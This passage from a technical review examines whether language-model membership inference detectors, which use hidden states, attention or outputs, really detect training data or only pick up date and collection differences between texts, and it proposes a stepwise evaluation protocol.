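The seen passages in WikiMIA describe events before 2017, and the unseen ones describe events of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a detector can exploit this difference in dates without querying a language model. The paper's simplest detector finds the latest date in a passage and labels the passage as seen if that date is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the seen passages, while the best published detector identified 43.2%. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order, identified 94.7%.

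Das and colleagues repeated the exercise on seven more datasets, six of text and one of captioned images. Their text-only classifiers beat the best published detector on all seven, though sometimes barely. On Wikipedia articles split by date, for example, the classifier's AUC was 0.799 and the detector's was 0.796.

Seen and unseen texts can also differ because of how researchers collected them. One dataset contains books that Project Gutenberg released online before and after a model's training data ended, matched by original publication year. *SoK*, a review of membership tests (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), reports that a bag-of-words classifier still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.997. Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its books. Cutting the first and last 10% of each book lowered the AUC only to 0.889, because the groups still differed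 in older spellings and typographic conventions.

Seen and unseen texts can differ even when they were written only a month apart. Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from February 2023, just before a model's cutoff, with papers from March. Their text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.534, so most of the difference was gone. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a formatting label from a conference with a March deadline.

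Such differences can help a detector that uses a language model in two ways. New names and topics are harder for a model to predict whether or not it has seen a particular passage, so perplexity tends to be higher on text that contains them. A probe trained on dated examples can also learn directly that newer topics go with the label "unseen".

A detector may still find memorization when the text-only score is high, because a dated test set can contain signals of both memorization and differences between the texts. But the detector's score cannot separate the two. A text-only score near 0.5 does not guarantee that the seen and unseen texts match, because Meeus and colleagues point out that their simple classifier gives only a lower bound on how much the texts differ.

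### MIMIR and the cost of removing overlap

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, built MIMIR so that seen and unseen texts would not differ in date. The Pile's creators had set aside a random part of the collection for testing, and the Pythia models were trained only on the rest. Duan et al. took seen texts from the training part and unseen texts from the test part. They used documents of more than 100 words and cut them off at 200 words.

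Output-based scores did little better than guessing on every subset except GitHub. Meeus and colleagues later tried eleven methods, several of them newer, on the other six subsets with Pythia-6.9B, and none scored above 0.54.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons. One is that models train on most of their data only about once, which leaves little trace. In models that had trained on the same data several times, detection improved with each additional pass. The other is that unseen texts often share wording with the training data, so the distinction between seen and unseen text is not sharp. They measured this overlap as the share of a text's seven-word sequences that also occur somewhere in the training data. A ten-word text has four such sequences, so one match gives an overlap of 25%. The average overlap was 41.0% for unseen PubMed Central texts and 76.9% for unseen GitHub texts.

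Removing unseen texts that overlap heavily with the training data creates a new mismatch, because the texts that remain are unusual. The table shows AUCs for three versions of the data. The main version of MIMIR removes an unseen text only if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data, while the strict version allows at most 20% overlap in seven-word sequences. The text-only results come from Meeus and colleagues, and the perplexity results, for Pythia-12B, come from Duan and colleagues.

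| Pile subset | Text-only, original split | Text-only, main MIMIR | Perplexity, main MIMIR | Text-only, strict MIMIR | Perplexity, strict MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.666 |
| Web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.516 | 0.539 | 0.574 |
| PubMed Central | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.780 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.527 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

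On PubMed Central, the strict filter raised perplexity's AUC by 0.274, but it raised the text-only AUC by nearly the same amount. High scores on the strict version are therefore weak evidence of memorization, as are scores on either version of GitHub.

This affects two of the detectors in the previous section. *LUMIA*'s AUC of 0.98 on PubMed Central came from a strictly filtered version. AttenMIA's results on the Pile probably did too, because Zaree and colleagues' perplexity scores for Pythia-6.9B nearly match those in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which used the strict version (0.664 on Wikipedia and 0.879 on GitHub). AttenMIA did best on code and mathematics exercises, the two subsets where the text-only classifier also did best on the strict version (0.860 and 0.799).

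For testing detectors, Meeus and colleagues recommend the main version of MIMIR without its GitHub subset. They also suggest planting unique texts in the training data, or fine-tuning a model on a random half of a small dataset. Planted texts may not resemble real ones, though, and fine-tuning may leave different traces from ordinary training. Where none of these options is possible, they suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff.

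*OLMo-Detect* (2026) measures how much a detector gains from mismatched texts. For each subject area, it compares one set of unseen texts with two sets of seen texts. The first seen set matches the unseen texts in quality, date range and wording, while the second matches only the number of texts and tokens. If a detector does much better with the second set, it is benefiting from the mismatch. *OLMo-Detect* tests 15 methods this way, none of which uses hidden states or attention weights.

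### A probe that led on dated texts

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, develop a probe for investigators who have a model's weights but no labeled examples of its training data. They start with texts the model cannot have seen, because the texts are newer than the model or ChatGPT wrote them for the purpose. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a random half of these texts and label that half as seen. They run all the texts through the copy and train a logistic regression probe on the hidden states from one layer. Finally, they apply the probe to the original model's hidden states for the texts under investigation.

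The probe reads only the last position. To focus the model on the text as a whole, the researchers put each text inside a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct.

They tested the probe on WikiMIA and on ArxivMIA, whose abstracts they also split by date. The table compares its AUC with that of the best output-based score and with the text-only classifier of Meeus and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Model | Best output-based score | Probe | Text-only classifier |
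|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.988 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.988 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.548 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.559 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

The probe leads the output-based scores by 0.023 to 0.044. But on ArxivMIA, a classifier that only counts words does equally well. The lead also nearly disappears at a 5% false-positive rate, where the probe detected an average of 11.8% of the seen texts and the best output-based score detected 11.0%.

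The researchers avoided the most obvious problem by labeling the probe's training texts at random, so the probe could not learn from them that older texts count as seen. But the probe may still respond to familiar topics, as perplexity does. The researchers also chose the layer and learning rate by testing them on a fifth of the dated benchmark, which could favor settings that pick up differences in date.

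The prompt's wording mattered as much as the choice of detector. For TinyLLaMA on ArxivMIA, the AUC was 0.592 with the chosen prompt. Without any prompt, it was 0.543, slightly below the best output-based score.

### The same probe on planted texts

Liu and colleagues also tried a test that didn't depend on dates. Yonatan Oren and colleagues had trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with benchmark questions deliberately mixed into its data. It saw questions from PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, once, and questions from CommonsenseQA twice. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 of these questions with 1,000 others from each benchmark:

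| Detector | PubMedQA (one copy) | CommonsenseQA (two copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| zlib ratio | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| Neighborhood attack | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| Probe | 0.540 | 0.519 |

The neighborhood attack, the best output-based score here, compares a text's loss with the losses of 100 copies that each have one word replaced. The probe beats it by 0.010 on one benchmark and 0.019 on the other. After the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for tuning, about 800 remained in each group, so the AUC of a useless detector would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The probe's 0.540 is therefore unlikely to be chance. But the zlib ratio's 0.461 is almost as far below 0.5 as the probe's result is above it, and training on the questions should not push the zlib ratio's AUC below 0.5. The two sets of PubMedQA questions may differ slightly in a way that affected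 both detectors.

Liu and colleagues accept that detection was poor and attribute this to the small number of copies. Meeus and colleagues ran a test that removes this excuse. They applied the probe to the nonsense passages they had earlier planted in books, some of which occurred 1,000 times in the model's training data. The AUCs below compare 500 planted passages with 500 that the researchers generated in the same way but left out:

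| Copies | Perplexity | Reference ratio (LLaMA-2 7B) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.542 | 0.482 |
| 100 | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.460 |
| 1,000 | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.480 |

Both output-based scores improved with the number of copies, so the model's output contained a detectable trace of training, but the probe never did better than guessing. Because the trace was detectable, this is the clearest failure of an internal-state detector among the tests on randomly chosen texts.

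This negative result applies to only one particular probe. The method assumes that fine-tuning a copy of the model changes its hidden states in the same direction as the original training did, and nobody has tested that assumption directly. A prompt about correct statements may also work poorly on strange, unreadable passages. A probe trained on other planted passages from the same model might have done better.

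### Braun's stricter protocol

Braun designed *Excess Separability* as a correction to the method of Liu and colleagues. It tests whether hidden states separate a set of suspect test questions from a set of clean reference questions more than the difference in the texts would explain. The result applies to the whole set, not to individual questions.

The first requirement is that nobody could tell from the text alone whether a question is in the seen or unseen set. Randomly choosing which questions to include in training guarantees this. Held-out data from the same collection, or new questions written to match an old benchmark, can come close. Splits by date or source don't qualify. Most benchmarks have no suitable reference set, so the protocol can't be used on them.

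The second requirement is to read the hidden states before the answer appears. A hidden state computed after the correct answer reflects how well the model predicted it. If the suspect questions are a little easier than the comparison questions, a probe could separate the two sets by difficulty. Even if the sets are equally hard, contamination makes the model better at the suspect questions, so the probe might only detect the inflated score it was meant to explain. Braun objects for this reason to the prompt used by Liu and colleagues, which asks the model to evaluate the text.

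The protocol then trains a separate linear probe on each layer and tests it on held-out questions. Each probe's balanced accuracy, $\text{BA}_\ell$, is the average of its accuracies on the suspect questions and on the reference questions.

Braun found that subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can falsely indicate contamination. In simulations without contamination, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 3.0% when the text-only classifier used 96 features and 98.8% when it used 1,200. With a fixed number of examples, the larger classifier was less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison.

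Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes across the layers:

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{BA}_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

The weights $w_\ell$ increase with depth and sum to zero. Suppose a model has three layers with weights −1, 0 and 1, and the probes' accuracies are 0.52, 0.56 and 0.57. Then $T$ is 0.05. Subtracting the same text-only accuracy from all three accuracies leaves $T$ unchanged, so $T$ no longer depends on the size of the text-only classifier.

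But ordinary differences between texts can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. To correct for this, Braun uses a placebo, a comparison between two groups of reference questions, none of which the model has seen. The groups are chosen to differ on some surface feature by about as much as the suspect and reference questions do, judged by how well a probe separates them at the embedding layer. Any change across layers in this comparison must come from the texts. The adjusted statistic subtracts it:

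$$T_{\text{adj}} = T - \sum_\ell w_\ell P_\ell$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the balanced accuracy of layer $\ell$'s probe on the placebo. If the placebo accuracies in the three-layer example are 0.52, 0.55 and 0.56, they account for 0.04 of the 0.05, and $T_{\text{adj}}$ is 0.01. In one simulation where surface differences were much easier to detect in deeper layers, this correction cut the false-alarm rate from 71.7% to 5.0%. The correction requires twice as many reference questions as suspect ones, so that the placebo groups are as large as the groups in the main comparison.

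A permutation test then measures how often chance alone would produce such a large result. It shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference", refits the probes and recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $B$ times:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a result at least as large}}{1 + B}$$

If 7 of 1,000 shuffles match or exceed the real result, $p$ is 8/1,001, or about 0.008. Refitting matters because training on a different sample would produce a different probe. A method that saved computation by keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of simulations, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for the permutation test. Braun made the refitting fast by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix only has to be computed once, so 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds instead of a projected 1.9 hours.

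### What Braun found in real models

Braun first applied the protocol to Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using 500 texts each from the Pile's training and validation data for GitHub and for Wikipedia. The text-only classifier was right 49.0% to 52.1% of the time, so the texts were well matched. None of the four comparisons showed a sign of training, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00.

Both models gave positive results on WikiMIA, but the protocol does not allow them to be interpreted because the text-only classifier reached about 86%. The placebo results show why this caution is needed. Although the placebo contained only unseen texts, its probe accuracy varied across layers by 29.1 percentage points in the smaller model and 12.6 in the larger one. On the Pile texts, the variation was less than 4 points.

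The most important test is the one on randomly chosen PIQA questions mentioned earlier, which used another of the deliberately contaminated models from Oren and colleagues. Braun ran it with two numbers of copies and two amounts of text:

| Copies in training | Text the probe could use | Original p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record (44 words) | 0.210 | 0.312 |
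| 50 | Question only (7 words) | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The correction deals with a flaw that Braun found while running the tests. The permutation test treats the placebo as exact, but the placebo changes with how the reference questions are randomly split. Braun repeated the split eight times for each comparison, and the placebo's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. The corrected test adds this extra variation to the shuffled results.

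For the comparison with the lowest p-value, the ratio was 1.31. If the two sources of variation are independent, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times the original. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.4 standard deviations above zero. Dividing 2.4 by 1.65 gives about 1.5 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.07, close to the 0.0745 that Braun reports.

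The pattern of results is also evidence against a real detection. The lowest p-value came from seven copies rather than fifty, and with seven copies, the results for the full record and the question alone were in opposite directions.

These null results may not hold for other models or benchmarks. The Pythia models are small and saw most of their data about once, and only one contaminated model was tested, on one benchmark. A linear probe at one position can also miss a signal that is nonlinear or spread over several tokens. The test can miss small effects too. In simulations with 200 suspect questions, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one to two percentage points in probe accuracy between the embedding layer and the peak. When the surface feature used for the placebo was a poor choice, the chance of detection fell from 82.5% to 45.0%.

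The weights may also suppress some signals, because they increase linearly and sum to zero, so they are close to zero in the middle layers, where memTrace found its strongest signal. Braun also did not compute the contaminated model's perplexity or any other output-based score on the PIQA questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the output contained a signal that the probe missed.

### The puzzle of memTrace

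memTrace's high scores came from the main version of MIMIR, so dates cannot explain them. Meeus and colleagues' text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.516 on the Wikipedia texts, 0.508 on PubMed Central and 0.497 on Hacker News. For Pythia-410M, memTrace reached 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81. On its face, this is the best evidence that internal states reveal membership when outputs do not.

This result and Braun's null result for the same model on Wikipedia texts could both be correct. Braun's probes are linear and test only for a change across layers, so they could miss a signal in the variation between tokens, just as *LUMIA*'s averaging could.

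But AUCs near 0.9 would be unusually high for detecting membership in a model's original training data. Hayes and colleagues tested a reference-model attack on models with up to a billion parameters, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The small effect of model size is another reason for doubt. Larger models usually memorize more, yet on Hacker News memTrace's AUC was 0.82 with Pythia-70M and 0.83 with Pythia-6.9B, a model about 100 times as large.

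The results for LLaMA-7B are the hardest to reconcile with memorization. Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, so MIMIR's labels show which texts were in their training data. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately. That data included Wikipedia, but the Pile's split into training and test sets had no influence on which articles it contained. A true membership detector should therefore score about 0.5 on LLaMA. Makhija and colleagues report 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.85 on Hacker News, both the highest of the seven models, and 0.80 on PubMed Central.

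MIMIR's overlap filter removes unseen texts that are mostly copies of text in the Pile. LLaMA is more likely to have seen such texts elsewhere, so the filter could create a weak link between the labels and LLaMA's training, but that link could hardly produce an AUC of 0.90. At least for LLaMA, memTrace is probably detecting a difference in the texts or in how the experiment handled them. The same difference could explain much of its success with the other models.

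A bag-of-words classifier could miss several differences between seen and unseen texts. Line breaks, spacing and unusual characters affect a model's tokens but not a list of common words. Text length affects some of memTrace's features, and although a large difference in length should have shown up in the word counts, a small one might not have. Makhija and colleagues also ran texts in batches of 32 and padded the shorter ones, so the padding could have differed between the groups if seen and unseen texts were in separate batches. However, they excluded padded tokens from their features.

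No independent team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of memTrace. One useful check would be to train its classifier on features from a model that saw none of the texts and see whether the AUC falls to 0.5. Another would be to test memTrace on the coin-flip document pairs of Banaei and colleagues.

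## Are the output-based baselines given a fair chance?

The output-based baselines usually don't get a fair chance. Most papers compare an internal-state classifier trained on labeled texts with an output-based score that gets no training, so part of the reported gain may come from the labels. Stronger output-based methods exist, and some improve on simple scores as much as many internal-state detectors do. No published study appears to have tested how much hidden states add to a well-trained output-based classifier on matched texts.

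### Labels, feature counts and the choice of layer

memTrace's random forest trained on about 1,600 labeled texts from each Pile subset. Perplexity, its baseline, only ranked the texts. Labels can teach a classifier how to combine weak signals, and they can also teach it any remaining difference between the seen and unseen texts.

Output-based detectors can learn from labels too. CAMIA, from *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), uses the whole sequence of token losses instead of only their average. *OLMo-Detect* compared CAMIA with a version trained on labeled texts. The seen and unseen texts were well matched, with text-only AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine subject areas. Training raised CAMIA's average AUC from 0.65 to 0.68, which only equaled the zlib ratio's average.

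That small gain came from training on about a tenth of the texts. In a further test, increasing the share from 10% to 50% raised the AUC by another 0.04 to 0.06. memTrace and LUMIA trained on 80% of their texts, so they may have gained more from labels than CAMIA did here. But when the trained version learned from eight subject areas and was tested on the ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61, below the untrained version's.

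The number of features also matters. A classifier with hundreds of features might detect that seen texts contain slightly more line breaks, which can't be detected from a single perplexity value. A fairer output-based baseline would be a classifier that receives the loss, rank and entropy at every position, or 600 numbers for a 200-token text. However, more features can also cause overfitting.

Choosing the layer that scores best on the test texts inflates the result. With 200 seen and 200 unseen texts, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.029. If the results from a model's 36 layers were independent, the best of the useless probes would have an average AUC of about 0.56. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 36 layers were equivalent to five independent ones, the average would be about 0.53.

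LUMIA reported the AUC of its best-scoring layer, which inflates the result. Its average gain over the best output-based score on seven Pile subsets was only 0.036, and layer selection could account for part of that gain, although averaging over three splits reduced the inflation. The baseline is inflated too, because it is the best of several output-based scores on the test texts.

Some detectors described as internal also use features that don't require access to hidden states, such as final-layer entropy in memTrace and the loss in G-Drift. A fair comparison would count these as output features.

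### Stronger ways to use the output

The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) ran nine output-based methods on the same 32-token WikiMIA texts with LLaMA 30B. The AUC was 0.694 for perplexity, 0.907 for RECALL, and 0.968 for Con-ReCall, the best method. Con-ReCall measures how a text's probability changes when it follows a passage known to be in the training data and when it follows one known not to be, so it also uses labeled examples.

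RECALL was the best output-based method in the AttenMIA experiments, averaging 0.901 on texts of this length, compared with 0.990 for AttenMIA. If Con-ReCall averaged about 0.97 on the same five models, AttenMIA's lead would shrink from 0.089 to about 0.02. All these detectors may be relying on the difference in dates, but the choice of baseline would still change the apparent gain.

A baseline that does well on one benchmark can fail on another. On *OLMo-Detect*'s matched texts, RECALL's AUC averaged only 0.46. On GSM8K questions it was 0.10, because an unseen question placed before a seen one acted as a worked example and made the seen one easier to predict. Fine-tuned score deviation often beat memTrace on WikiMIA, but it lowered the average AUC of each of the four scores that *OLMo-Detect* combined it with. Researchers therefore need to test several output-based methods and use separate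 tuning texts to choose among them.

Making better use of token losses can also improve output-based detection without labels. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared each token's loss in a fine-tuned model with its loss in the original model. The largest drops in loss were poor evidence of membership because they occurred on words common throughout the subject area, which became easier to predict in both seen and unseen texts.

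These large improvements can dominate an average. The method instead moves short windows across the text and counts how many have a lower loss in the fine-tuned model. A 100-token text has 98 three-token windows, and one extreme value affects at most three of them, so it has limited influence on the count. The final score combines several window lengths.

Across eleven datasets, this raised the average AUC to 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of thirteen baselines. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 14.6% of the seen texts, up from 5.2%. The AUC gain of 0.085 is larger than most of LUMIA's gains on the Pile, and it came entirely from output probabilities. But these models had recently been fine-tuned on the texts, which makes detection easier than it is for original training data.

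A classifier can also learn from output probabilities at every position. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues trained one on models they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew which texts each model had seen (*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026). The classifier learned only from natural-language texts but reached an AUC of 0.865 on code. This approach provides labels without access to the tested model's training data, and researchers could train a hidden-state detector the same way for comparison.

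### Combining scores over a whole dataset

In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues combined many output-based scores to test whether a model had trained on a dataset. They fitted a linear model to weight the scores, then applied it to new texts. Finally, they used a t-test to compare the combined scores of the suspect texts with those of texts known to be unseen.

Combining evidence across texts can reveal a signal that is too weak to classify any one of them. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal curves whose averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for single texts is only about 0.53. But with 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages is about 2.2 times its standard error. In a one-sided test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

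With 1,000 data points, the method distinguished the training and validation parts of the Pile for Pythia-12B, with p-values below 0.1, a lenient threshold. The result doesn't show which individual texts the model memorized, but it shows that trained combinations of output-based scores can find a signal where single scores appear close to useless. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) used the same approach for documents and collections, training its linear combination on 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts. Hidden-state detectors trained on a similar number of labels should have to beat a combination like this.

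### What reference models can extract from the loss

The strongest output-based attacks use reference models to learn what loss to expect for each text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of their study of strong attacks, used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. For each text $x$, some reference models train with it and others train without it. LiRA fits a normal curve to the losses in each group and compares the tested model's loss with both:

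$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{loss}_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{loss}_\theta(x))}$$

Suppose a text's loss averages 2.8 in models that trained on it and 3.0 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.8, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4. With even prior odds, there is an 88% chance that the model trained on the text. Perplexity alone could not support this conclusion, because a loss of 2.8 would be ordinary for many other texts.

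Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of web-text collections. In most experiments, they used 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given text. The table shows AUCs for models that trained once on an amount of text suited to their size:

| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
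| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Training repeatedly on the same data made detection easier. In a separate run, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten.

LiRA's AUC for the 140-million-parameter model also depended on the output statistic. It was 0.678 with the loss but only 0.576 with the model's raw scores. The number of reference models mattered too. With four, LiRA reached 0.594, while a related attack called RMIA reached 0.643. A weak result from one way of using the output is therefore poor evidence that the output contains little information.

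Even a strong attack can be unreliable for individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models with 302 million parameters on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. LiRA's AUC was stable, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, its decisions on 18.4% of the seen texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 models. Testing a detector on one trained model may therefore be enough to estimate its AUC, but not to show that it reliably recognizes a particular text.

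These experiments tested only outputs, so they don't directly compare outputs with hidden states. If a controlled experiment has reference models, both the output-based and hidden-state classifiers should receive the reference losses.

### Generated text alone

Some attacks don't need probabilities at all. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, gave a model the first half of a text and sampled 50 or 100 continuations. They scored each continuation by how much of the real second half it reproduced:

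$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the real text in matching runs of at least } L \text{ words}}{\text{words in the real text}}$$

Suppose the real continuation is "the cat sat on the mat by the door" and the model generates "the cat sat on a mat by the door". If $L$ is 3, the matching runs are "the cat sat on" and "mat by the door". They cover eight of the real continuation's nine words, so the coverage is 0.89. The attack keeps the highest coverage among the sampled continuations.

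On the Pile subsets in MIMIR, coverage, which is computed from generated text, had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54 across four Pythia models. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, and comparing the loss with that of a smaller model from the same family gave 0.56 to 0.62. Coverage did nearly as well as perplexity, but neither did much better than guessing.

Coverage did better on a benchmark that pairs old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, with an AUC of 0.64 for LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.58 for Min-K%, the best probability-based method. The pairing removes most differences in topic, though later edits may still differ in style. For GPT-4o, coverage's score fell from 0.83 on a benchmark with unrelated older and newer articles to 0.55 on the paired versions, so much of the higher score probably came from differences between the older and newer texts.

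Hallinan and colleagues call attacks that use token probabilities "white-box". Chen, Du and colleagues call the same access "score-based black-box", and *OLMo-Detect* calls it "grey-box". Wu and Cao reserve "white-box" for access to weights and activations. Hallinan and colleagues did not test hidden states, so when they report beating white-box attacks, they mean that attacks using generated text did better than attacks using token probabilities.

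### A stepwise test

A fair test would measure what internal features add after the classifier already has the text and the output. This is the idea behind conditional probing, applied to memorization:

1. Randomly choose which texts the language model trains on. Divide all the texts once into training, tuning and test sets for the detectors.
2. Use the same type of classifier and the same tuning budget for every set of features. For example, try 20 settings for each.
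3. Fix the layer in advance, or choose it using only the tuning texts.
4. Train a classifier on text features alone, such as word counts, length, punctuation and compressed size.
5. Add output features, including token losses, ranks and final-layer entropy, along with reference losses if they are available.
6. Add the internal features.
7. Compare the last two classifiers on the same test texts, with a paired confidence interval and results at low false-positive rates.

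The following invented results show why the intermediate steps matter:

| Detector | AUC | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with a threshold | 0.55 | |
| Classifier with text features | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier with text and output features | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Classifier with text, output and internal features | 0.73 | 0.01 |

A paper that compared only the first and last detectors would report a gain of 0.18, even though the internal features added only 0.01. The text-only AUC of 0.70 also shows that these seen and unseen texts are poorly matched, since it should be close to 0.5 with a successful random split.

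The output features are added before the internal ones because the two overlap. In the reverse order, hidden states would get credit for information that the output also provides.

A gain of only 0.01 in AUC needs a paired confidence interval, which accounts for the correlation between the two classifiers' AUCs. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen test texts, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.011. If the two AUCs varied independently, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.02 to 0.04. But the classifiers score the same texts and share most of their features, so their AUCs are likely to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.02. Researchers can estimate the paired interval by repeatedly resampling the test texts and recomputing both AUCs on each sample. They should also retrain the classifiers on new samples of training texts,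 because the choice of training texts also adds chance variation.

Results at low false-positive rates matter because a detector can be useful even if it barely raises the AUC. Suppose the internal features move a typical 3% of the seen texts above every unseen text. Those texts previously outranked 72% of the unseen texts on average, so the AUC rises by only $0.03 \times 0.28$, or about 0.008. But the detector could now catch nearly three percentage points more of the seen texts without adding a false alarm. Measuring this requires many unseen texts, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm per 1,000 unseen texts.

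If the last step produces a gain, researchers can repeat it with hidden states from a model that trained on none of the texts. A similar gain would suggest that the original model's hidden states help because they encode how difficult each text is, not because they contain a trace of training.

### Which parts researchers have tested

Several studies have carried out parts of this test:

| Study | Relevant steps | Main gap |
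|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | Same type of classifier for final probabilities, all layers and token ids | No combined text and output baseline |
| Makhija and colleagues (memTrace) | Well-matched texts in several subsets, held-out test texts | Output features mixed with internal ones |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (LUMIA) | Text-only results for dated benchmarks | Best layer reported, no trained output classifier |
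| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Planted questions, separate tuning texts, results at a 5% false-positive rate on dated texts | No trained output classifier |
| Zaree and colleagues (AttenMIA) | Results at a 1% false-positive rate | No trained output classifier |
| Braun | Text-only classifier, fixed layer weights, permutation test | No output features |
| *OLMo-Detect* | Matched texts, text-only and trained output classifiers, results at a 5% false-positive rate | No internal features |
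| Hayes and colleagues | Random split, reference models, results at low false-positive rates | No internal features |

Haviv and colleagues came closest to isolating what intermediate layers contribute, but they labeled each idiom by whether a model completed it, not by whether it was in the model's training data.

Makhija and colleagues also trained classifiers on single layers, so the final layer had the benefit of labeled examples too. But the final-layer classifier's features included more than the model's output and left out the probability of the token that actually follows. Training the same random forest on token losses and final-layer predictions, then adding the other memTrace features, would show how much of memTrace's lead over perplexity comes from internal states.
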